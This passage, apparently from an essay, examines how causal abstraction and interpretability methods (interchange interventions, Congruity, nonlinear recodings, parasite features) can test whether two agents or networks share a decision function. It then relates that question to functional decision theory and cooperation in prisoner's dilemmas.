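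The table program does pass, however, if we count the entry it must fetch before acting as a separate variable. We can align that entry with B, since it is "cooperate" exactly when R is larger, and replacing it with "defect" would make the program defect. This shows that the high-level model is too simple to separate a reason for acting from a decision already made, because B and the action always carry the same information in that model.

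A small addition to the example separates the table program from the subtracting and sorting programs. Suppose the agent acts by pressing a left or right button, and a label tells her which button means "cooperate". The high-level model works out B from the payoffs, then uses B and the label to pick a button. The table now lists a button for every combination of payoffs and label. In one run, R = 3, P = 1 and the left button means "cooperate". In a second run, R = 1, P = 3 and the right button means "cooperate". Suppose we replace the intermediate value in the first run with the one from the second. In the high-level model, B becomes false, and the agent presses the right button to defect. The subtracting and sorting programs also press the right button. But the table program's intermediate value is the button it looked up, which in the second run was "left" and meant "defect". After the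 swap, it presses the left button, which means "cooperate" in the first run.

A defender of the table program could combine the fetched button with a stored copy of the label and call the result B. This is the same kind of recoding that turned the shortcut circuit into the matching circuit, and it has the same drawback. To change B without changing the label, she would have to work backwards to the button the program was already about to press.

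Interchange interventions can also show that a plausible description is wrong. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. It computes three intermediate values: the amount by which the first number exceeds the second (or 0 if it does not), the amount by which the second exceeds the first (or 0), and the sum of the two numbers. It then adds these three values and halves the result. For 1 and 5, the values are 0, 4 and 6, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify this to a model that checks which number is larger and returns it, and they present this model as a constructive abstraction.

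The simpler model gives the right output on every ordinary run but fails an interchange test. If we run the network on 1 and 5 but replace its first two intermediate values with those from a run on 5 and 2, which are 3 and 0, the network adds 3, 0 and 6, halves the sum and returns 4.5. The same interchange in the simpler model makes it treat the first number as larger, so it returns 1. The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, while the subtracting program uses only its sign.

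Real systems rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers also measure how close the match is. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the low-level and high-level models give the same output. This average can hide a few large failures. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* instead uses the high-level model's worst error over the interventions considered. An agent who cares about rare, high-stakes games would have reason to prefer this stricter measure.

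### When two agents share a decision function

The same test can compare two agents. They share a decision function at a given level if one high-level model is a constructive abstraction of both their decision processes. The alignment maps can differ. For example, one agent might store B as a number and the other as an ordered list. This gives a precise meaning to "computing the same function", a phrase FDT's founders left undefined.

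For the three programs, in the version without buttons and with the table lookup as a single step, the answers are as follows.

| What the high-level model contains between payoffs and action | Subtracting program | Sorting program | Table program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Which payoff is larger | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| R minus P | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
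| The sorted list of payoffs | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

A model containing R minus P fits the sorting program, even though that program never subtracts, because the sorted list includes both payoffs and so determines their difference. The list's order shows whether the difference is positive. The subtracting program's intermediate value does not determine the list, however, because it is 2 for payoffs of 3 and 1 and also for payoffs of 4 and 2. Constructive abstraction therefore depends on what information each step carries and how later steps use it, not on what a programmer calls the step.

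Ben, who follows a stored rule to cooperate in symmetric games, resembles the table program. He never compares the payoffs, so he and Ann do not share a decision function at any level that includes this comparison. They can share one at a level that includes only the game and the action.

Fixing a high-level model and the allowed alignment maps also removes the puzzle about the chain of small changes that turned mergesort into insertion sort. The model either fits a given program or does not, so there is a definite answer to where along the chain, if anywhere, it stops fitting. Allowing approximate fit brings back part of the puzzle, because two programs that each roughly match the model can differ more from each other than either does from the model.

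None of this determines which high-level model to use. Rubenstein and colleagues say they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and they deny that there is a correct model. Beckers and Halpern think what counts as an inessential difference is partly "in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is also no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They propose one that is stricter than constructive abstraction. It requires interventions to have matching effects overall, and it also requires each high-level mechanism, such as the rule that sets B, to correspond to a definite arrangement of low-level mechanisms. They leave open how often real examples meet this condition.

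### Testing for a shared method without stating it

The tests above require someone to propose a high-level model first, and perhaps nobody knows what to propose for a large neural network or a brain. Sun and Toneva, whose networks for recognizing rearranged numbers were described earlier, developed a way to test whether two networks use the same method without having to specify it.

Sun and Toneva call a high-level causal model of a network an interpretation, and any network it fits an implementation. A network can have many interpretations, and an interpretation can have many implementations, so comparing one network with another may reveal only accidental differences. They therefore compare the whole family of implementations for each interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They also define a graded version that measures how far apart the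 two families are.

Nobody can list every implementation, so they use an approximation called Congruity. Given two networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find parts of each network that do not affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants, which should still use the same method as the original.
3. Check whether each network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of states count as close if a linear formula can convert each into the other with little error.
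4. Repeat the comparison many times from both sides and turn the results into a score from 0 to 1.

The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, which makes the two families easy to tell apart. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, because the other network is then indistinguishable from another variant by this measure.

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on the networks for recognizing rearranged numbers, where they knew the right answers because they had chosen the methods. Networks with the same method scored high, and the scores given earlier for different methods also came from this procedure. The procedure can therefore detect broad similarities between methods as well as exact matches, but someone still has to decide how high a score counts as similar enough.

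They then tested two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Other researchers had already found that the GPT-2 models do this with one mechanism and the Pythia models with another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared internal states on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

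These results are good evidence that the procedure can detect a shared method in models of very different sizes. They are weaker evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar system, because Sun and Toneva used the earlier findings to decide which parts of the models to alter. Two pairs also scored higher than expected, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with medium GPT-2 and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with small GPT-2. Sun and Toneva suggest a cause but do not establish it.

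In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: labelling words by part of speech, and predicting the next word or symbol in ordinary text. The average score across all predictions was 0.48. Predictions of articles and prepositions scored about the same, but predictions of closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation scored clearly higher. Sun and Toneva had expected this because those symbols depend mostly on grammar. A network can therefore share a method with another process on only some of its outputs, just as two people might reason alike about symmetric games but not about much else.

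Congruity still requires a researcher to choose a level, because, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge, the level depends entirely on which alterations are used to produce the variants. Allowing only tiny alterations gives a detailed comparison of methods, and allowing large ones makes it coarser. The procedure also moves no values between the two networks, so a high score is less direct evidence of a shared reason than a successful interchange intervention on each.

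A similarity score for internal states is least informative at coarse levels. Sun and Toneva prove that similar internal states imply similar interpretations, but their guarantee weakens as an interpretation specifies less of the network's workings. At the coarsest level, which includes only inputs and outputs, the subtracting program and the table program share a decision function however much their internal states differ, so a low score would not show that their decision functions differ.

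## Why one computation fits many high-level descriptions

One decision process can have several correct descriptions. The subtracting program from the previous section fits both a model containing R minus P and a coarser one that records only which payoff is larger. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example from machine learning. An engineer can correctly describe the same training run as stochastic gradient descent, which is a general method for training neural networks, as Adam, which is one version of that method, or as Adam with particular settings, such as a specific learning rate.

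Rival descriptions at a single level cause more trouble. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations of a network incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but attribute different algorithms to it or locate the same algorithm in different parts of it. Even after Ann has picked a level, she may not know which decision function the other player runs if rival algorithms all fit him.

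### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small neural networks on logical operations such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler operations, using different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1, then whether only the right input is 1, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

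Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It is small enough for an exhaustive search, and they searched it in two ways:

- They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly without the rest. They found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the units' actual values. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.
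- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps, accepting only perfect scores on interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms fit.

The searches were repeated on networks with hidden layers of different widths. From a width of two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

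The totals overstate the problem for functional decision theory (FDT) because they count an algorithm again each time it appears in a different place. Two agents can share a decision function even if it sits in different parts of their brains. It matters more that two different algorithms fit one network perfectly. Suppose Ann's reasoning fits only the first algorithm, and another player, Cara, reasons in a way that fits only the second. The network then shares one decision function with Ann and another with Cara, but Ann and Cara share none at that level. Sharing at least one function at a level is therefore not transitive, even when every fit is exact.

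It is unclear how far these results extend to larger systems. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations than networks that learned one, and the number fell clearly up to four operations. A brain that uses the same parts for many kinds of decision may likewise have fewer competing explanations.

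Preferring simple explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more unit.

### Without limits on recoding, any algorithm fits

These searches took the network's units as they were, without the recodings introduced in the previous section. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction rules out very little if every recoding is acceptable. Given a network that solves a task, any algorithm for that task fits the network under some recoding and passes every interchange intervention. Their theorem has five assumptions:

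- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite strings of text do, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs never produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, and still have a spare unit in every layer.
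- The network already gives the correct output on every ordinary run.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. For example, they prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the assumption about different inputs before training, if they compute with unlimited precision. They acknowledge that some networks violate the assumptions.

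The proof constructs a recoding one layer at a time:

1. Give every internal state that can arise at this layer its own value in every unit. This is possible because the states form a list, while a unit can take any real number as its value, and there are far more real numbers than places on a list. Any single unit is now enough to identify the input.
2. Interpret one unit as a variable in the algorithm. The unit identifies the input, so a rule can translate its value into whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input.
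3. Replace that unit's value with its value from another run. The units now disagree. One might point to input 17 while the others point to input 4. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the recoding is still free to assign it to any unused internal state of the network.
4. Assign it to a state that makes the network output what the algorithm would output after the same replacement. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such states exist, and there are always enough unused ones.

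The recoding therefore already contains the algorithm's answer to every replacement. The network only has to supply enough distinct states and be able to produce each output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this "extreme overfitting", which means fitting known cases so closely that the result may be useless for new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a stronger version of arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a naive definition of computation, claims about what a system computes are trivial.

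A recoding can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn recodings from examples. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task described earlier, in which the model names the recipient in a sentence about giving. Their algorithm chooses the answer based on the order in which the two names appear.

With a powerful enough recoding, this algorithm scored 100% on interchange interventions in untrained models with random parameters. Those models could not do the task, and the two smallest never learned to. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network answers correctly on ordinary runs. The models gave the algorithm's answers only after the interventions, so checking their answers on ordinary runs would have revealed the mismatch. The high score suggests that the recoding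 itself had learned to do the task.

Powerful recodings also removed evidence about where a computation happens. In a small network trained on the matching circuit's task with pairs of objects, the circuit fit well under rotations in the early layers and much worse in the third. This seemed to show where the network compared the objects. With a more powerful recoding, the circuit fit almost perfectly at every layer, and it scored over 80% even in a version of the network with random parameters.

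Sutter, Minder and colleagues could not fit one algorithm for the same task, which stores the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. It scored about 50% under every recoding they tried. They think their recodings were not powerful enough to find the fit, so learned recodings fit fewer algorithms in practice than the theorem allows.

The recodings needed for a good fit became simpler during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the recipient task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer recoding fit nearly perfectly throughout training, and recodings with one or two layers eventually fit perfectly. The fit of linear recodings roughly tracked the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

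This pattern suggests measuring how much of an algorithm is really in a network by the simplest recoding that works. An algorithm that needs an elaborate recoding would then count as less present than one that needs only a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this view somewhat appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They know of no principled way to weigh the simplicity of a recoding against the accuracy of the fit.

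### Parasite features

Linear recodings, which include rotations, are too limited for the construction in the proof, but they can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a unit whose value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes.

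A recoding can nevertheless make it look as if gender controls the verb. Suppose the model also has a unit for number and writes a plural verb when that unit is above 0. The gender and number units are −1 and −0.5 for a sentence about a man, and 1 and −0.5 for a sentence about a woman. Both subjects are singular, so the model writes "is" in both cases. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new variable that runs diagonally between gender and number. Replacing this variable in the man's sentence with its value from the woman's sentence adds 1 to both units. They become 0 and 0.5, so the model writes "are".

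For linear recodings in general, an interchange intervention on one variable has the form

new state = b + (r · (s − b)) w,

where b is the original state, s is the state in the other run, r is the direction in which the recoding measures the difference between them, and w is the direction in which it then moves the original state. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other linear recodings can measure a difference in gender and then move the state mostly in the direction of number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, because it combines two directions that have no causal connection in the model's ordinary operation.

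A linear recoding can provably create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are distinct enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

A rotation followed by a linear recoding of just two variables revealed a parasite feature in a real model, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. Through this feature, the subject's gender strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural. Features found with rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects. The model does not choose between singular and plural verbs by gender in ordinary sentences, so this rule is not a plausible description of how it works.

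The arithmetic example is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Other researchers had suggested that such a model might add the ones, add the tens, and keep a separate variable for whether to carry a 1. If so, replacing this variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible recoding found one that changed the answers in the expected way.

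Two further tests suggest that Llama does not use this variable to add. Removing the two dimensions that contained it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also trained recodings in which the same distinction between carrying and not carrying changed the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying would not change an answer by 7, so success with a change of 10 is weak evidence that the model carries. Llama might still represent carrying in some other way.

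The difference between a parasite feature and a real one can be visible in the model's internal states. When the researchers examined how the Pythia model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, the direction that separated the subjects also changed the verb. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the subjects was at right angles to the one that changed the verb in the recoded space. This helps identify suspicious cases, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not think that all parasite features must have this pattern.

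### Which recodings are harmless

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which recodings cannot create these problems. They start with a low-level model whose variables are already grouped into blocks, one for each high-level variable. Any one-to-one recoding within a block preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. So does moving the variables to new positions, as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

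Their example of an unsafe recoding has two variables, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. The recoding renames X2 to Y2 and replaces X1 with Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 if they match. It loses no information. But X1 is 0 exactly when Y1 equals Y2, so the intervention "set X1 to 0" becomes "copy Y2 into Y1", which depends on the current value of another variable. The recoding that turned the shortcut circuit into the matching circuit had the same fault, because it defined B2 from both D1 and D2.

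This result does not justify banning recodings that mix variables, because the rotation that revealed the matching circuit in a trained network also mixes units. Zaghw and colleagues show which changes are safe once someone has identified the right blocks, but the theorem about unlimited recoding makes identifying them difficult.

### Prediction as a constraint

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some recoding. Even a contrived recoding shows how someone could, in principle, control the network. But they do not accept that every such algorithm is a good explanation of what the network does. People usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, so a good explanation should help them predict how the system will respond to new inputs or change with further learning.

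One example is a child who can look at two shapes and two faces and tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, she may have a concept of sameness that applies only to shapes and faces. An algorithm can be used to make this sort of prediction only if new inputs reach the right internal variables. That is likely if the child already thinks with those variables, and very unlikely if they come from a recoding that someone constructed to fit her past answers.

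Evidence from language models partly supports this view. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a recoding for the recipient task on one set of names, and it scored very well on those names but poorly on a different set. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear recodings helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

Testing on new inputs does not always expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences that described food or entertainment in positive or negative terms. They found a recoding that made the topic control whether the model judged a sentence positive or negative, although the judgement should have depended on the adjectives. When they tested the recoding on nouns and adjectives they had not used to train it, it still made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative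 to the alternative, on average. Exposing such a feature may require another kind of test, such as removing it and checking whether the model still works.

The result also depends on which new cases we consider. The online essay *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A high-level model in which the other input determines the output still passes a test for causal abstraction. It makes wrong predictions only when the inputs can differ. Similarly, if Ann played only games in which both players always received the same payoff, a description on which she considers only the other player's payoff could pass a test.

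One reader of the essay suggested adding a condition to the high-level model, such as "the two inputs are equal". The essay's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation good. Another exchange below the essay was about a more general limit. For any range of inputs, someone could build a system that fits a description throughout that range and departs from it on the next input. No finite set of tests can rule this out, so researchers also need assumptions about what kinds of system they are likely to meet.

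Even with such assumptions, requiring good prediction does not pick out a single level, and Geiger, Harding and Icard do not claim that it does. The requirement rules out many contrived descriptions but still leaves more than one harmless description. For example, "cooperates if R minus P is positive" and "cooperates if R is larger than P" both predict what the subtracting program will do with payoffs it has never received. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits on recodings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. If they are right, someone comparing a person with a program may have to use a different standard for each.

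### What carries over to decision processes

The experiments all concern neural networks, and the theorem about unlimited recoding relies on units that can take any real value. Ordinary computer programs have only finitely many states, so the theorem does not apply directly to them. But the definition of abstraction under recoding applies to any causal model and allows any recoding. For example, the shortcut circuit has only 0s and 1s, and a recoding still turned it into a circuit that works differently.

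For FDT, accepting every recoding would mean choosing a coarse level. Under the theorem's assumptions, two processes that make the same choices on a class of problems fit all the same algorithms for those problems. They therefore share a decision function at every level between the algorithm and the choices, and calculating an answer is no longer distinct from looking it up. If the table program were a network that met those assumptions, it would fit the models containing R minus P and the sorted list as well as the subtracting and sorting programs do. Anyone who thinks such differences in method should affect Ann's choice has to reject some recodings.

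Requiring good predictions would restore some of these differences, depending on what Ann wants to predict. The description "the same choices on symmetric games" correctly predicts what she and Ben will do in new symmetric games, but it fails when they play other games. It may also fail after further learning, since a lesson that changed how Ann weighs outcomes could change her choices in symmetric games too, while Ben kept following his stored rule. If Ann wants a description that covers these cases, she has a reason to prefer a finer one, so the level to use depends on which cases the description should cover.

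Ann has less reason to look beyond the present case if she will play Ben once and never meet him again, because she may not care how he would play other games or what he might learn later. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that if someone wants to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more to demand than a fit under some recoding. They add that people are almost never in this situation. Ann comes close to it, but she still needs to know whether Ben would have made a different choice if she had chosen differently. Neither a list of his past choices nor watching him play new games would tell her this.

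## From a shared description to a dependence between choices

One high-level model can fit two people's decision processes even if neither person's choice affects the other's. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should still suppose that both choices would change together. Inferring this from the shared model requires several premises, one of which is easy to overlook.

Suppose Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma against Mia, whom she has never met. Ann subtracts the payoff for mutual defection from the payoff for mutual cooperation, while Mia sorts the two payoffs, like two of the three programs described earlier. The argument for dependence goes like this:

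1. One high-level model fits both Ann's decision process and Mia's.
2. Each player's act follows from that model's output.
3. Ann does not yet know the output.
4. Therefore, while she deliberates, Ann should suppose that both acts change together.

The interchange interventions described earlier could test premise 1. Premise 2 rules out slips, such as deciding to cooperate and then pressing the wrong button.

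Premise 3 matters because Ann can learn about one choice from the other only while she is uncertain. Yudkowsky explains this in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which outlines a forerunner of FDT. He imagines a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Someone knows the exact starting state of both machines but has not worked out the answer. When she learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, she concludes that the Venus display does too.

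An ordinary causal model does not explain her conclusion. Under that model, if neither machine affects the other and she already knows everything that affects either one, she should learn nothing about Venus from the Mars display. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. This variable also helps her reason about faulty machines. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, she would treat all three displays as evidence about the correct result. If she had known the product from the start, she would have learned nothing new about Venus from the Mars display.

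Ann must also lack better information about Mia. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a game in which 20 people cooperate or defect by post. Each cooperator gives every other player $2, and each defector gives herself $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting players' choices tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she has no reason to cooperate. The worker tells the other players his predictions too, and most of them defect. Oesterheld proposes that players act as they would have committed to act before hearing any predictions.

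The three premises let Ann infer Mia's choice from her own. That is enough for evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. But under FDT, Ann must intervene on a variable in her model, so she also has to know which one to set. The conclusion follows only if she should set the output of the shared model rather than her own steps.

### Where to make the supposition

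In FDT's graph, arrows run from one shared output to each player's steps, and from those steps to that player's act. If Ann sets the shared output, both acts change, and she cooperates as she would against a copy. If she sets only her own steps, only her own act changes, and she defects. A misfiring neuron in Ann's brain would also change her steps without changing the shared output.

Causal abstraction does not determine which variable Ann should set. The high-level model fits each player separately. Changing its intermediate value corresponds to changing a difference in Ann's head or a sorted list in Mia's, and no single physical change alters both. The fit therefore shows that two variables follow the same rule. Replacing them with one variable that has arrows to both players is a further step.

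Yudkowsky and Soares describe this step using the distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while under FDT she intervenes on the type. A single merged variable for Ann and Mia cannot represent the change to Ann alone that she would imagine under CDT.

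Anna Salamon's essay *Decision theory* (2009) compares three things an agent could imagine changing: her act, the physical workings that produce it, and the output of the algorithm those workings carry out. The agent treats whatever she changes as unrelated to everything that isn't downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who imagines changing only her act takes both boxes. One who imagines changing her workings takes only the opaque box, because the predictor scanned her brain and different workings would have led to a different prediction. But in a prisoner's dilemma against a player who cannot scan her, changing her workings doesn't affect the other player, so she defects. Only an agent who imagines changing the algorithm's output cooperates, if she thinks the other player is likely enough to run the same algorithm.

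One reader of Salamon's essay wanted to drop the abstract algorithm and compare the processes in two heads directly, just as we can see that two plants are similar without treating them as copies of an ideal plant. The reader added that it may be impossible to find out whether two programs always give the same results, so talk of a shared algorithm can hide a comparison that nobody can make. This warning is fair, but FDT needs a variable for Ann to set, and a similarity between two heads does not provide one.

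MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show more precisely where the theories disagree. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with another variable for the mechanism that determines it. An act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each thing she might observe. They apply this to twins with identical source code. A computer compiles the code, or translates it into a working program, and this gives both twins the same decision rule. They draw the situation in two ways:

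- In the physical graph, the source code has an arrow to each twin's decision rule, and each rule has an arrow to that twin's act. Changing one twin's rule means changing what her own machine produced, so the other twin's act stays the same.
- In the logical graph, one twin's rule has an arrow to the other's. Changing her rule means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so both acts change.

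Both graphs describe the same two machines. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as choosing the rule r that maximises

E(V | do(Rule = r))

in the logical graph, where V is again the payoff. They also consider updateless CDT, under which an agent chooses the best rule without first taking account of what she has observed, but uses the physical graph.

| Theory | What the agent sets | Graph | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a twin |
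|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act | Physical | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateless CDT | Her rule | Physical | Takes the opaque box | Defects |
| FDT | Her rule | Logical | Takes the opaque box | Cooperates |

An agent who chooses a rule instead of an act therefore cooperates with her twin only if she also supposes that the change applies to every copy of her code. EDT involves no intervention, so an agent who follows it cooperates whichever graph she uses.

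The shared variable can also include more than one answer. Suppose two copies of an agent receive cards numbered 1 and 2, and win only if they press different buttons. An agent who considers only her output for card 1 has no good way to work out what the other copy will do. If she instead chooses a whole rule covering both cards, such as "left for card 1, right for card 2", both copies win. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer agents to choose whole rules, although it makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

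The best reason to set the shared variable is that when Ann deliberates, she is working out how her reasoning should end, and a misfiring neuron would be a failure of that reasoning. If Mia were an exact copy of Ann in exactly the same situation, and both decided deterministically, they could not reach different conclusions, as Oesterheld points out. The reason is weaker for the actual Mia, because Ann could make a mistake in subtraction while Mia sorted the payoffs correctly. Ann therefore has to suppose a change in what their two methods have in common.

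A defender of CDT can reply that experiments can test the physical graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe one in which a researcher finds sufficiently similar agents, assigns them acts at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and records their payoffs. Nobody knows of a similar experiment for the logical graph, because a researcher cannot make the same code compile differently everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this gap in FDT. An updateless version of EDT needs only observed frequencies, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute.

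### Wentworth's abstraction-first proposal

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), John Wentworth asks when we can accurately describe running code as an agent that maximises some objective, rather than asking what an agent should suppose.

For Wentworth, an abstraction is valid if the low-level details of separate parts are independent once we know the high-level variables. In his example, an astronomer predicting the movements of distant stars can represent each star by its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. Once she knows these, learning about the plasma in one star gives her no further information about the plasma in another.

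Two copies of a program fail this test if we draw a boundary around only one of them. The details we leave out include the structure of its calculation, which the other copy shares. Wentworth compares them to two organisms of the same species, since the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other. If we draw the boundary around both copies and their source code, the shared details are all inside it. We can then describe the whole as a single agent that chooses both acts, which is close to FDT's advice that each copy should choose as if for both. The whole still has to maximise something, so we couldn't draw a boundary around every copy of an arbitrary script and call the result an agent.

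If the approach works, it would replace some vague questions about whether a decision is optimal with more definite ones about whether a description is valid. It would also give agents a reason to randomise at times, because random choices can make one copy's details independent of the other's.

One of the two large gaps Wentworth admits is that he cannot say why an agent should care about shared details that do not affect the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs depend on what each copy does, not on how she calculates it. His tentative answer is that an agent does not know her own behaviour in advance, so she can infer from the details she shares with another copy that their behaviour will match. He calls this answer "hand-wavy", and it would also bring in logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows), which he would prefer to leave until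 later. He suspects that an intervention could instead replace information about the agent's behaviour with other information, but he has not worked out how.

The other gap concerns agents who arrive at the same function without sharing any structure, as two species might through convergent evolution. Here Wentworth defers to the researcher Abram Demski, who had argued that decision theory should deal with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, not necessarily with those who just happen to have the same code.

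In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked why it should matter to someone calculating the sun's path if two other stars happened to be identical. Wentworth replied that details can match by chance, as when two dice land on the same number, without harming the abstraction. It fails only if the details are systematically correlated given what we know, for example if an astronomer studying solar flares could improve her predictions by looking at flares on other stars.

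Another reader doubted that the theory could avoid logical uncertainty, because describing a person as an agent discards more information than logic requires. Wentworth answered that most abstractions summarise systems whose details we never knew. For example, someone who hears that there is a tree nearby does not know its species or size. He added that each abstraction is valid only for certain questions, so it need not contradict the details it leaves out. This reply is less convincing for an agent who has read her own source code, and could in principle calculate what she will do, than it is for a tree.

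A third reader observed that decision problems are always about what "you" should do, while Wentworth's test compares two descriptions from the outside. Wentworth said he was trying to get rid of the first-person view. An outside observer, however, doesn't choose how the copies act. She can use the test to learn that treating the copies as separate agents would miss a correlation, but not to determine whether a copy inside the boundary should suppose that both acts change.

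Ann and Mia also show how the proposal can disagree with a test for a shared function. The same high-level model fits both, but if they developed their methods independently, they share no low-level structure beyond what most people have in common. Wentworth's reason for drawing the boundary around two copies would then not apply to them. Conversely, identical twins might have very similar brains and still follow different decision rules because one took a course in game theory.

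### Whether the players must agree for the same reasons

A match between two choices is more informative when we know why it occurred. We learn nothing from a match that is an accident, like two coins that both land heads. Oesterheld thinks people are good at judging such cases because they do it every day. Suppose a woman injures her right arm and bandages it, and a man later injures his left arm. We expect him to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or hers, because we understand why she bandaged her right one.

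"She bandaged her right arm" and "she bandaged her injured arm" are both true, but only the second helps us predict what another person with an injured arm will do. Oesterheld's general rule is that if someone acts only for a particular reason, her act is no evidence of what people who don't know or care about that reason will do. So if someone cooperates only because similar reasoners will probably cooperate too, her choice is no evidence that 19 players who reject that argument will cooperate.

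The rule also prevents an agent from identifying with whichever function would benefit her most. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about Dennis, and if they all reason as he does, each concludes that "everyone should cooperate except me" and they all defect.

Ann and Mia can cooperate for the same reason even though they use different methods. Each cooperates because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, and each would defect if the payoffs were reversed. Ben, in the earlier example, followed a stored rule that would have him cooperate either way, so he cooperates for another reason. One reader of Salamon's essay similarly said that ordinary people who cooperate on instinct are following an algorithm of being honourable. Such a person might cooperate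 whatever Ann concluded.

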